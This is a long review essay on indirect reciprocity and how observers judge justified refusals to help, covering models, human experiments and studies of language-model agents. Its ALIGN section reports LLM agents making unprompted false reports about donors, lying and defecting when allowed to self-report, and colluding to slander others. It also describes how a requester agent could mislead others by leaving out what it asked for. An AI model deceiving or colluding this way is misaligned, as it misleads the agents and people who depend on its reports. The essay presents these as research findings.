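The assumption of independent opinions is a simplification that fits best when each observer has watched different encounters. If they all watch the same ones, their opinions will be similar, with some agents regarded as good by nearly everyone and others by almost no one. In *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) work out how these differences between agents develop, using the share of the population that regards each agent as good.

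This matters a great deal for simple standing. If everyone sees every act and only the 1% errors are independent, the same kind of calculation gives a long-run g of about 0.98 instead of 0.91. Almost all observers then excuse about half of all refusals, because nearly everyone regards the recipient as bad. They condemn the other half, which come from donors that have misjudged a well-regarded recipient. Under stern judging, g still ends at 0.50, though it takes dozens of rounds to get close.

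### Which rules survive private assessment

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested the leading eight in simulations where agents missed some acts, misread others and kept their own opinions. Only three of the eight evolved, including Staying. None of the three could sustain full cooperation, and cooperation fell considerably when errors were common. Simple standing and stern judging were among the five that failed to evolve.

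Simple standing may have failed because these populations contained many defectors, and under that rule, unlike under Staying, defectors can regain good standing by refusing to help one another. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) shows that cooperation can be stable under simple standing even with private opinions, but never under stern judging. The two findings may be compatible, because a rule that can keep out a few defectors once everyone follows it may still be unable to spread among defectors.

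*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models groups in which each member decides whether to contribute to a common pool after considering the standing of all the others. In this model, observers gain more by avoiding false condemnation than by avoiding false excuses. Accidental refusals and wrongly assigned bad labels did similar damage, and reducing either raised many combinations of rules to the highest level of cooperation. Wrongly assigned good labels made defectors harder to identify, but reducing them only made some additional, less cooperative combinations stable.

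Wei and colleagues also found that a loss of reputation can become permanent. In 12 of the 128 most robust combinations, if too few agents are in good standing, the population moves to a state in which nearly everyone has a bad reputation and stays there. When agents interact in pairs instead of groups and assessment is public, an occasional error in an agent's favour is enough to start a recovery.

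### Ways to reduce disagreement

One remedy is to replace "good" and "bad" with a score, so that a single error rarely changes how an observer treats an agent. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) models observers who add a point for each act they approve and subtract one for each act they condemn. In the main example, scores run from −5 to 5, and an agent counts as good if its score is at least zero. Four of the leading eight achieved cooperation rates well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of acts.

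Scores also help a population recover from disagreement. Schmid and colleagues proved that after a single disagreement, a population using any of the eight rules is at least as likely to return to agreement with scores as without them, and on average does so at least as quickly. In their simulations, recovery time grew in proportion to population size with scores, but could grow faster with two labels. However, an agent with the top score can refuse five good recipients and still count as good, so observers will be slow to notice if it had helped only to gain trust.

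Random forgiveness works less well. In their 2021 simulations, Schmid and colleagues let observers excuse 5% of the acts they would otherwise have condemned. Followers of the rule then had a lower opinion of one another and a higher opinion of defectors. Because each observer forgave different acts, forgiveness created disagreements, as errors do.

Another remedy is to judge a refusal from the donor's point of view, by asking whether it was right given what the donor thought of the recipient. Radzvilavicius and colleagues studied this approach, which they called empathy, in 2019 and found that it increased cooperation by reducing unjustified refusals.

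The earlier formula shows how much this can help. If an observer uses the donor's opinion of the recipient with probability E and its own otherwise, then under stern judging it approves an act with probability 1 − 2(1 − E)g(1 − g). At E = ½ this is identical to the formula for simple standing, and g is 0.91, up from 0.50 at E = 0. At E = 1, g reaches 0.99, as under public assessment. But the observer has to know what the donor really thought, and a free-rider can always claim to have thought badly of the agent it refused.

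Michel-Mata and colleagues propose a remedy that does not require anyone to agree beforehand. They use Berger's "look twice, forgive once" test, in which observers condemn an agent only if two of its past acts were both bad. Berger used the test with image scoring, and Michel-Mata and colleagues show that it also sustains cooperation under stern judging when opinions are private. In their model, the recipient gains five times what the donor gives up, observers misjudge 2% of acts, and donors fail in 2% of their attempts to help. Under both rules, more than 99.8% of encounters ended in help once agents using this test had taken over.

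Two independent errors about the same agent are rare, about one in 10,000 if observers misjudge 1% of acts, so disagreements seldom start. Checking two acts but condemning the agent if either looks bad makes disagreements more likely, because the observer has more chances to misjudge one.

Agents in the model usually evolved to observe only two acts, even though observing more was free. Observers that looked at more acts were more accurate, but they also gave good reputations more readily, which let less careful agents refuse occasionally without losing standing. For the same reason, an agent that helps at random some of the time can invade a population in which everyone looks at two acts and forgives once. Adding some stricter observers can keep it out. The method also needs enough agents using it at the start, because a single one cannot spread in a population of defectors.

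Observers can also reach agreement by talking to one another. *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018) reports numerical evidence, found soon after the 2018 simulations, that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) models gossip as a remedy for private disagreement.

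How agents should weigh gossip against their own experience is less clear. According to a University of Zurich summary of a 2024 model by Cavaliere and colleagues, when agents put their own information first, they were less polarised and defectors invaded less often, but cooperation was limited. Populations in the model did best when agents focused on their friends, relying on past experience or friends' recommendations.

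A public institution goes further and keeps a single list that everyone uses. This makes assessment public again and returns g to 0.99 under both second-order rules, but everyone also shares the institution's mistakes. If it wrongly lists the warehouse agent as bad, no discriminator will help that agent until the entry changes, whereas some would still have helped if opinions were private. Michel-Mata and colleagues add that gossip, empathy and institutions all work less well where people communicate badly or distrust institutions.

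### When the refused agent is the only witness

Gossip helps only if it is accurate, and the best-placed witness to a refusal is often the agent that was turned away. If the purchasing agent asks for home addresses and gets nothing, it can announce that the warehouse agent refuses to cooperate, which is literally true but leaves out what it asked for. It can also falsely claim that its request was ordinary.

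In the first worked example, learning that the request was harmless raised the probability that the refuser is a free-rider to 85%. But if malicious requesters always call their requests harmless, the freight agent learns nothing from a report that the request was harmless, and should keep the probability at 62%, the same as for an unexplained refusal.

The error is far larger when half of the requests an agent receives are harmful. The correct probability is then about 18%, but an observer that takes the report at face value would still estimate 85%.

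More reports help if they come from independent requesters. Two reports raise the probability to 96% in the ordinary case, but only to about 30% for the agent that receives many harmful requests. The freight agent should therefore check who is complaining. The requester may be the problem if several well-regarded agents have refused it. An agent is more likely to be a free-rider when several well-regarded requesters complain about it, although requesters can work together to create that impression.

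### ALIGN: gossip among language-model agents

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents can sustain cooperation when the recipient is the only witness. Its system, the Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network (ALIGN), gives each agent one module for deciding whether to help and another for writing public messages about others.

In the main experiment, nine agents played a donation game in which the donor gave up 1 and the recipient gained 5. No pair met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor directly. Each agent was the donor four times. After each encounter, the recipient chose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and wrote a short message about the donor, which every agent could read from then on. Agents were told to care only about their own payoff and that the game would continue indefinitely, but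 it stopped after 36 rounds.

Zhu and colleagues first analysed the game mathematically. They assume that agents value a payoff one round later at γ times a payoff now. A donor that keeps helping pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c again in the one after, and so on. The total value is

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

If γ is at least c/b, helping is worth at least as much as refusing and never receiving help again, which has a value of zero. In the experiment γ was 0.99 and c/b was 0.2, so cooperation was possible in principle. Universal refusal was also stable, because an agent gains nothing by helping if nobody acts on the gossip.

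The proof that gossip can support cooperation uses a strategy that handles justified refusals badly. Donors help anyone whom no recipient has reported for refusing, and recipients truthfully report what donors did. A donor that refuses to help a reported defector is therefore reported too, and later donors refuse to help it. The donor would do better to help the defector, which is the same flaw that image scoring has. Cooperation can still be stable if everyone stops helping after any reported refusal, but that rule distinguishes even less between justified and unjustified refusals. Messages that follow a second-order rule, such as those Lin and colleagues describe, would avoid the problem.

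In the proof, recipients also have only a weak reason to tell the truth. A recipient's report does not affect its own later payoff, so it neither gains nor loses by lying. But a requester that wants to discredit an agent for refusing to help it could gain by lying.

The experiments covered four chat models and four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The table gives the share of encounters in which the donor helped, averaged over five runs. The last two columns come from a test in which recipients could send only a 1 or a 0 instead of a message.

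| Model | No gossip | Messages in five tones | 1 or 0, agreed meaning | 1 or 0, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 47% | 26% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 56% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 36% | 19% |
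| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 99% | 20% |

Gossip increased cooperation in all eight models, six of which never cooperated without it. Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models in particular respond to incentives. When the instructions said that the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, so that helping would in theory no longer benefit the helper, all four reasoning models refused almost every time despite the gossip. GPT-4o Mini still helped in 96% of encounters, so its high score in the main experiment may reflect a general tendency to help more than any use of reputation.

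DeepSeek's reasoning model also helped more often as γ, the weight given to the future, increased. It never helped when γ was 0.1, helped 80% of the time at 0.5, and always helped at 0.99. This fits the theoretical threshold of 0.2.

Gossip also helped outside the donation game. In a simulated market, sellers chose whether to sell high- or low-quality products, and buyers reviewed the sellers. With DeepSeek's reasoning model, the share of high-quality products rose from 11% without reviews to 99% with them. But in an investment game, Kimi-K2-Instruct invested nothing with or without gossip.

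Zhu and colleagues conclude from the test with ones and zeros that simple signals cannot replace messages in natural language, but the evidence is mixed. When agents had no agreed meaning for the signals, cooperation collapsed in several models, for instance from 98% to 20% in o4-mini. Once they knew that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, four of the eight models did as well as with messages. The other four did worse, but with only five runs each, the differences were not much larger than their margins of error. The agents most needed a shared understanding of the signals, and a one-bit label can be enough for that.

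### Defectors and slanderers in ALIGN

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that refused every request and sent no messages. The other agents criticised it and helped it less the more often they encountered it. Reasoning models criticised it more harshly than chat models did.

Refusing this defector was justified, but the experiment made such refusals unusually safe because the defector never reported the agents that turned it away. A real free-rider would have a strong incentive to complain, and observers would then have to decide whether to believe it.

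A second test used two colluding agents that always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues explain that capable agents compared public reports with their own experience, gave less weight to the false criticism, and stopped helping the colluders.

These slanderers were easier to catch than the purchasing agent would be because they refused everyone, so any agent that asked them for help learned directly that they were bad partners. A malicious requester can build a good record by reliably helping others before it makes a harmful request, so if a donor refuses, the complaint comes from an agent that everyone trusts.

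Some agents made false reports without being told to deceive. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite received nothing from a donor and then publicly praised it for cooperating. In another, Qwen3-235B-Instruct received help but announced that the donor had refused, and advised others to withhold help from it. Cooperation often survived such mistakes, but the second report was unfair to a donor that had helped.

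Zhu and colleagues also let donors report on their own acts, so donors could lie. LLaMA 4 Maverick then helped in 15% of encounters, down from 94%, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct never helped, while DeepSeek's reasoning model remained fully cooperative and honest.

ALIGN measures how much agents cooperate and earn, not how accurately they judge whether a refusal was justified. A population can reach 100% cooperation without any agent having to make that judgment, because nobody refuses. All requests in the donation game are harmless, so a false report has to misstate what the donor did. The purchasing agent, however, could mislead others by truthfully reporting the refusal and leaving out what it had asked for.

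### Other donation and reputation studies

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) avoided the problem of unreliable witnesses by giving agents records of others' interactions. Successful strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, followed by those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues point out that cooperation depended on favourable starting conditions, and that the game had a known end, so purely self-interested agents should not have cooperated.

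Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons*, combined gossip with direct experience. In their system, RepuNet, agents keep explicit reputation scores, update them after encounters and gossip, and use them to decide whether to stay connected to one another. Zhu and colleagues object that some of the agents were altruistic from the start, which makes cooperation easier. Still, cutting a connection leaves fewer refusals for others to misjudge than refusing each request separately, much as free choice of partners did in Roberts's simulations.

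## How people judge those who refuse to help

An assessment rule can excuse justified refusals only if observers consider the recipient's standing. In most models, observers do this by assumption. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people actually do it, in experiments that record whom participants help when money is at stake, what they look up before deciding, or what they think of someone who refused.

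### Whom people help

People give more to those who have given to others. Wedekind and Milinski showed this in 2000 in an experiment where Swiss students could give each other francs, and *Cooperation through image scoring*, a replication with six groups of ten players, found the same main result. Neither experiment shows whether people excuse justified refusals, because image scoring and simple standing both predict more giving to recipients who have helped.

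In 2001, Milinski and three colleagues set up a game in which image scoring and simple standing make different predictions. Each of 23 groups had six ordinary players and a seventh whom the experimenters had secretly told to always refuse. Under both rules, a donor should refuse to help this player, but only simple standing excuses the refusal. According to Milinski, the other players turned down donors who had refused the seventh player almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than simple standing predicts. The donors seemed to expect this. They made up for refusing the seventh player by helping others more often, which would have been pointless if they had expected the group to excuse them.

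Players in 12 of the groups received both first-order and second-order information, while players in the other 11 received only first-order information. This made no obvious difference. Milinski thinks this is probably because all players had watched every earlier move, so even those given only first-order information could have known whom each donor had refused. If so, the comparison is a poor test of whether people use second-order information. The penalty is better evidence, because players still held it against donors who refused the seventh player, even though everyone had seen that player refuse repeatedly.

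Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, controlled more tightly what donors knew. Their 192 students played 14 rounds and never met the same person twice. A gift gave the recipient $1.25 and cost the donor either $0.25 or $0.75. Some donors knew nothing about the recipient, some knew the recipient's last choice, and the rest also knew whether the person affected by that choice had helped or refused in their own previous choice. At both costs, donors gave most often when they had this second-order information. The table shows how often they gave to each kind of recipient.

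| What the recipient last did | Donor gives up $0.25 | Donor gives up $0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Helped someone who had helped | 91% | 66% |
| Helped someone who had refused | 80% | 49% |
| Refused someone who had refused | 75% | 32% |
| Refused someone who had helped | 50% | 29% |

Donors were somewhat kinder to people whose refusal was justified (third row) than to those whose refusal was not (fourth row), but the difference was not statistically significant at either price. The 25-point difference at the lower price is based on few decisions, because donors in that condition gave almost nine times out of ten, which left few refusers to react to. The evidence that donors distinguished between the two kinds of helper was slightly stronger, but it was not statistically significant either.

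Second-order information also barely changed how donors treated refusers overall. Donors gave to them 39% of the time without it and 35% with it. The extra cooperation came from giving to people who had helped, which rose from 60% to 80%.

None of the four assessment rules fits the table well. The refusal in the third row counts as good under both simple standing and stern judging, so it should have earned as much help as the act in the first row. Under stern judging, the act in the second row should also have earned less help than the refusal in the third. The students instead treated any help as better than any refusal, and the circumstances made smaller differences within each of those two groups.

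Researchers have interpreted the experiment in opposite ways. Milinski says its results were similar to his own, while Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, count it as evidence that people do use second-order information. Milinski's interpretation fits how participants treated refusers, and Tateishi and Imada's fits how participants treated helpers.

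Whether donors had recently received a gift themselves mattered about as much as the recipient's record. Donors who had received a gift the last time they were recipients gave 71% of the time, compared with 33% for those who had received nothing. So some people refuse a helpful stranger because somebody else has just refused them. No assessment rule in the literature discussed so far accounts for this reason, and an observer would easily mistake such a refusal for free-riding.

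### What people look up

A donor who ignores second-order information may not care about it, or may not think it's worth the effort to find out. In *Indirect punishment and generosity towards strangers* (Ule, Schram and colleagues, 2009), 140 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten. A donor could give up 200 units so that the recipient gained 250. The donor always saw the recipient's last three choices, and could pay a small fee to see what the recipient had known when making them.

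Among players who followed a recognisable strategy, 25% used the extra information in roughly the way simple standing requires. Another 45% to 50% rewarded a good record of helping and ignored the circumstances. The rest helped everyone, refused everyone, or helped just enough to keep up their own record. Players who looked into the circumstances earned less on average than those who went by the record alone (13.8 against 14.8 units a round in one version of the game, and 11.3 against 14.3 in the other). These differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign that looking into the circumstances raised players' earnings.

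Donors could also pay 50 units to hurt the recipient. This was only symbolic in six groups, but in the other eight the recipient lost 250 units. Donors in those eight groups did this in just 3.4% of their decisions, and they more often responded to unkindness by simply refusing to help. But refusals alone were a weak deterrent. Players who refused everybody earned more than anyone else in the six symbolic groups, and their earnings were about three quarters lower in the other eight.

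*Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016) used the same payoffs with 160 people and looked more closely at what information participants wanted. Donors saw the recipient's last three choices in random order. In six groups, donors could also see, for free, the record that the recipient had seen when making one of those choices. In six other groups they had to pay 5 points to see it, and in the remaining four they couldn't see it at all.

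Refusals accounted for 62.5% of donors' requests for second-order information when it was free and 87.5% when they had to pay for it. Donors also looked most often when the record was mixed. Swakman and colleagues conclude that second-order information serves as a tie-breaker when the record alone doesn't settle the matter. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works against an agent that has had to refuse many bad requesters, because observers are less inclined to look into any one refusal when the record contains so many.

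Donors' decisions depended more on what they learned about refusals than about acts of help. In the statistical model, when a donor looked into a recipient's refusal, the odds of helping were about 16 times higher if the person refused had always refused others than if that person had always helped. When a donor looked into an act of help, the odds were only 2.8 times higher if the person helped had always been helpful. Of the players who consistently reacted to second-order information, all but one reacted to information about refusals. Simple standing predicts this focus on refusals, while under stern judging people would also care about misplaced help.

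In Swakman and colleagues' experiment, as summarized by Tateishi and Imada, about 40% of players relied only on the recipient's record, whether or not second-order information was free. About 30% used second-order information when it was free, but only about 10% did when they had to give up 5 points for it, one fortieth of what a donor gave up by helping. Part of that drop may come from the method, because Swakman and colleagues tested for this strategy only in players who had requested the information at least five times. Players helped most often when the information was free, on average 60% of the time compared with 48% when it was unavailable, but with so few groups the difference wasn't significant.

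Tateishi and Imada also report that Okada and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2018. Their 152 participants made 50 decisions about computer-controlled recipients they believed were real, and could see both kinds of information for free. Participants opened first-order information more often. If the recipient had helped last time, participants tended to help whatever the circumstances. If the recipient had refused, they were more inclined to check whether the refusal was justified.

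### The verdict on a justified refusal

Donors' choices about whom to help reflect both their opinion of the recipient and their own interests. Yamamoto and colleagues removed those interests in their 2020 experiments by asking people to rate a stranger. The three scenarios were a restaurant worker asking a colleague to take over a night shift, someone asking a neighbour for personal advice, and a donation game between two anonymous players. A separate group of 200 people judged each scenario.

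Participants rated the person who helped or refused on three statements, such as whether he was reliable. The three ratings sum to a total from 3 to 15, with a midpoint of 9. The medians were as follows.

| What the person did | Night shift | Personal advice | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |
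| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The median rating of a justified refusal was 9, the midpoint of the scale, in all three scenarios. The ratings had a single peak, in the middle. If half the participants had used simple standing and approved, and half had used image scoring and disapproved, there would have been two peaks. Yamamoto and colleagues leave open whether a middle rating meant "neither good nor bad" or "I don't know".

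Participants approved of people who helped a bad recipient, contrary to both stern judging and shunning. They withheld judgement only on people who refused to help a bad recipient, whereas under the Staying rule of Sasaki and colleagues they would also have withheld it on those who helped.

The "bad" people in these scenarios were only mildly bad. The restaurant worker often took time off for selfish reasons, and the neighbour talked about others behind their backs, but neither asked for anything harmful. An observer who is indifferent to a refusal to cover a lazy colleague's shift might well praise a refusal of a harmful request, such as one to hand over home addresses.

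Yamamoto and colleagues extended the night-shift scenario in 2025 by also varying the refuser's reputation. They collected 1,850 responses to 18 versions of the story, and each participant read only one. Each character could have a good reputation, a bad one, or none, and participants treated the absence of information as neutral. The table shows how participants judged the person who was asked for help.

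| Reputation before | Refuses a bad recipient | Refuses an unknown recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | good | neutral | neutral | good |
| Neutral | neutral | bad | bad | good |
| Bad | bad | bad | bad | neutral |

Reputations moved by at most one step at a time. Helping raised a person's reputation and refusing lowered it, except that refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged. Since the scale has a top and a bottom, the experiment can't show whether someone already in good standing gains anything more by helping.

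These verdicts are closer to theory than the word "neutral" suggests. An agent in good standing keeps that standing after refusing to help a bad recipient, as under the leading eight. People also avoid a weakness of simple standing, which lets defectors regain a good reputation by refusing to help one another, because they leave a refuser who is already in bad standing there until it helps someone.

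Participants were less forgiving when the recipient was unknown. Refusing such a person hurt the refuser's standing as much as refusing someone with a good reputation. An agent that refuses to help strangers as a precaution would therefore lose standing, at least among observers who judge like these participants.

Yamamoto and colleagues simulated a population under this rule, with b = 3 and c = 1, to see whether it could keep cooperating. When 2% of attempts to help failed and random newcomers entered at a rate of 2%, cooperation became almost complete, and most agents helped everybody except those in bad standing. With 5% failures and 1% newcomers, cooperation got stuck at about one third, and the most common strategy was to help only agents in neutral standing. The model leaves out misjudgements by observers, which did much damage in the models of private assessment.

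Tateishi and Imada then tested 604 people in Japan with a version of the donation-game scenario. Participants chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, and their choice placed them in one of two groups. They then rated 16 donors from 0 to 100. Donors and recipients could belong to the participant's own group or the other one, and each recipient had either given in all of the last five rounds or refused in all of them.

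Refusing a good recipient lowered a donor's rating by about 16 points compared with refusing a bad one. Again, the ratings of justified refusals were close to neutral. In the 2020 donation-game scenario, the median rating for helping was the same whether the recipient was good or bad, but here helping a good recipient earned about 4 points more than helping a bad one. This difference was about 6 points larger when the donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group than when both belonged to the other group. Group membership made no such difference to how people judged refusals, so they excused outsiders for refusing bad recipients about as readily as they excused members of their own group.

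Tateishi and Imada also asked participants whether they would give to each donor. The odds of giving were about three times higher for a donor who had refused a good recipient than for one who had refused a bad recipient, even though the same participants had rated the first donor much lower. One conjecture is that participants disliked recipients who had given five times out of five, since some research has found that Japanese participants like extreme altruists less than moderate ones. Tateishi and Imada say they have no clear explanation. The question was exploratory and the gifts were hypothetical, so the answers may not predict what people would do with real money. Still, people evidently don't decide whom to help simply by how they judge a past refusal.

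Judgments also depend on how the question is worded. Tateishi and Imada describe a 2008 experiment by Mashima and Takahashi in which 282 people judged donors in six scenarios. Participants considered helping a bad recipient more generous than helping a good one, but less socially appropriate. The generosity judgments alone would suggest that people reject stern judging, though the appropriateness judgments give it some support.

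### Why the experiments disagree

One common explanation is that second-order information overloads people's memory. Milinski suggests that standing might have failed too often in the past because it depends on complete information, whereas a net image score of +15 stays positive even if the observer has missed a few acts. Players in such games helped less often when experimenters had them say a few superfluous words before each interaction, which is some direct evidence that memory matters.

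Memory load probably explains some of the difference between Milinski's players, who had to follow seven people over 16 rounds, and Swakman's, who had everything they needed on one screen. But Ule's players also had the information on screen, and most did not use it. In the rating experiments, participants had nothing to remember and still gave no credit for a justified refusal. Effort may keep people from checking whether a refusal was justified, but it can't explain why they stay neutral after learning that it was.

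Tateishi and Imada's participants used second-order information in both groups, although the researchers had expected people to save effort by using it mainly within their own group. Tateishi and Imada suspect that players in the 2001 study had more to remember than their own participants, but say they have no sound basis for attributing the different results to this. Nobody has compared the same task under high and low memory load.

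The setting also matters. Tateishi and Imada's participants had to answer questions about the recipient's record before they could rate the donor. Their results show that people can use second-order information when it is shown to them, whereas Swakman's show how many seek it out. Players in the money games also had to protect their own reputations and earnings. In Ule's and Swakman's games, donors gave up 80% of what the recipient gained, compared with 20% or 60% in Bolton's. At 80%, a donor who feels lukewarm about a recipient has good reason to keep the money.

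The third difficulty is that most theories allow only two verdicts. If people regard a justified refusal as neutral, an experiment that offers only "condemned" and "excused" will misdescribe their view whatever the result. Suppose everyone considers a certain recipient neutral, and donors help neutral recipients half the time. A researcher who knows only image scoring and simple standing would conclude that half the donors use each rule, although they all judge the recipient the same way.

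This might account for part of the penalty in the 2001 experiment. Suppose two players have neutral standing. One meets a helpful recipient, gives, and moves up to good standing. The other meets the player who always refuses, also refuses, and stays neutral. If donors prefer good recipients to neutral ones, the second player will receive less help because it missed a chance to improve its reputation, even though nobody condemned the refusal. Donors could make up for this by helping more elsewhere, as Milinski's players did. This explanation is speculative because nobody asked those players what they thought of one another, and the penalty was almost as large as image scoring predicts.

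Bolton's results also make more sense on a graded scale, because a rule with two labels cannot produce three levels of giving. Donors gave most to people who had helped a helper, less to people whose refusals were justified, and least to people who had refused a helper.

### Intention, ability, cost and duty

In all these experiments, the refuser could have helped. In the 2025 night-shift story, the colleague who declined even "had plenty of time". This makes the results easier to interpret but leaves out most of the excuses people give in ordinary life. Moral psychologists have studied these excuses separately, mostly outside the donation game.

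People distinguish from infancy between someone who won't help and someone who can't. In *Unwilling Versus Unable* (2005), Behne, Carpenter and colleagues had an adult hand toys to infants and sometimes fail to deliver one. Infants of nine months and older were more impatient when the adult kept the toy on purpose than when she tried to hand it over and dropped it. Six-month-olds did not show this difference. *Intention-Mediated Selective Helping in Infancy* (Dunfield and Kuhlmeier, 2010) found that 21-month-olds preferred to help a person who had tried and failed to give them a toy rather than one who had been unwilling to give it.

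Adults also consider how the inability came about. In *Blame, Not Ability, Impacts Moral "Ought" Judgments for Impossible Actions* (Chituc, Henne and colleagues, 2016), participants were more likely to say that someone who could no longer keep a promise still ought to keep it if that person was to blame for being unable to. An observer who judges this way won't fully accept "I have no spare capacity" from an agent that gave its capacity away to avoid being asked.

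A refusal looks worse when helping would have been easier. Suppose a donor values each unit of the recipient's benefit at w units of its own, and has no other reason to help or refuse. It helps if w × b is greater than c, where b is the recipient's benefit and c is what the donor gives up. An observer can therefore infer from a refusal that w is at most c/b. With b = 3, an agent that refuses to give up 2 may still value the recipient's benefit at up to two thirds of its own. If it refuses to give up 0.03, it values that benefit at no more than one hundredth of its own.

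Even toddlers seem to reason this way. In *Not So Innocent*, Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2015) showed them two characters, one of whom could operate a toy more easily than the other. Both then refused to help. The children still preferred the more competent character but inferred that the less competent one was nicer.

This reasoning puts software agents at a disadvantage. Answering a query usually takes them very little effort, so observers will rarely believe that an agent refused to avoid work. They will look for another reason, and if they don't know of a good one, they may assume ill will.

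Observers also need evidence that the refuser made a choice. People often judge a harmful failure to act less harshly than a harmful act, even when the intention is the same. *The Omission Effect in Moral Cognition* (DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban, 2011) argues that this is because an omission usually leaves little proof of what someone decided. In the paper's experiments, some characters could have saved a victim but instead pressed a button that plainly had no effect. Participants judged them as harshly as characters who had caused the death directly. By the same logic, an agent that says "no" may attract more blame than one that never replies, although the explicit answer is more useful to the requester.

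Duty can change how people judge the same refusal. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020), in *What We Owe to Family*, found that people thought worse of someone who neglected a relative than of someone who neglected a stranger. They also thought worse of a person who helped a stranger instead of a relative than of one who did the opposite. This preference reversed when the person held a role that required impartiality. Observers who don't know the refuser's role can therefore misjudge the refusal even if they saw the whole exchange.

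Refusing to help a bad recipient is hard to judge because it both punishes a free-rider and saves the refuser money, so observers cannot tell which was the motive. Even when punishers pay to punish, observers give them little credit. Milinski notes that people gain reputation by rewarding others but not by punishing them, and that even "justified" punishment of defectors leaves a reputation neutral. Yamamoto and colleagues interpret their results as part of the same reluctance to approve of punitive behaviour. If they are right, making the refuser's motive clear would remove some of the doubt but would not necessarily earn the refuser praise.

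### What children do and approve of

Young children are selective about whom they refuse to help. In *Young Children Selectively Avoid Helping People With Harmful Intentions* (Vaish, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2010), 54 three-year-olds watched an adult harm or help another adult. The children later helped the harmful adult less often than a neutral one. They helped the helpful and neutral adults equally often, so they were avoiding the harmful adult rather than favouring the helpful one.

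A second study, with 36 children, separated intention from outcome. Children helped an adult less if she had tried to harm someone and failed, but not if she had caused harm by accident. So three-year-olds can withhold help without having seen any damage, which they couldn't do if they tracked only past outcomes. The study measured whom children refuse to help, but it didn't test what they think of another person who refuses for the same reason.

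Hamlin, Wynn and colleagues (2011) addressed that question more directly in *How Infants and Toddlers React to Antisocial Others*. Infants watched one puppet help another open a box and a third slam it shut. The helper or the hinderer then dropped a ball, and one new puppet gave it back while another took it away. Five-month-olds preferred the puppet that gave the ball back, whoever had dropped it, but eight-month-olds preferred the puppet that took it away when the hinderer had dropped it.

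Yamamoto and colleagues cite this result as a reason to expect people to accept justified refusals, which makes the adults' neutral verdicts more surprising. Differences between the two tasks could explain this discrepancy. Taking a ball away is a harmful act, not a refusal, and it leaves less doubt that the puppet acted against the hinderer. The infants also had to choose between two puppets, so they could not express a neutral opinion. An infant who only disliked seeing the hinderer rewarded would have reached for the same puppet as one who approved of punishment.

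The evidence from infants has also become weaker. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca et al., 2025) reports a replication of an earlier, simpler experiment by Hamlin's group, in which one character helps a climber up a hill and another pushes it down. Of 567 infants aged about five to ten months, tested in 37 laboratories, 49% chose the helper, which is no better than chance. The replication did not include the puppets with the box and the ball, so it doesn't directly contradict the 2011 result. But to judge those who mistreat a hinderer, infants must first recognise the hinderer as bad, and the replication found no sign that they preferred the helper to the hinderer in the simpler scene.

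## How a refuser can show its reasons

An observer often can't find out whom a refuser turned down, and many people in the experiments didn't look even when they could. The refuser usually knows its reason and can supply some evidence itself, either by giving up whatever it saved by refusing or by stating the reason.

### Giving up what the refusal saved

In *The price of being seen to be just*, Tanaka, Ohtsuki and Ohtsubo (2016) propose a strategy they call intention signalling. It builds on something Milinski's players already did, which was to make up for a justified refusal with extra generosity. The strategy adds one decision to the donation game:

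1. The donor chooses whether to give up c so that the recipient gains b.
2. A donor that has not helped, on purpose or by mistake, chooses whether to throw away a sum s, which is equal to c. Nobody receives this money.
3. Observers regard the donor as good if it helped or threw away s, and as bad if it did neither.
4. Later donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones.

An agent that follows the strategy always signals when it has not helped. As under image scoring, observers need to know only what the donor did, so two observers who disagree about the recipient's standing can still agree about the donor.

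The signal works because a free-rider refuses in order to keep c. In the earlier example, b = 3, c = 1 and there is a 0.9 chance that the donor next needs help from a discriminator.

| What the donor does | Gives up now | Expected later help | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Refuses and throws away 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Refuses and throws away 0.2, if observers accept that | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
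| Refuses and gives a false reason, if observers believe it | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Refuses and does nothing more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

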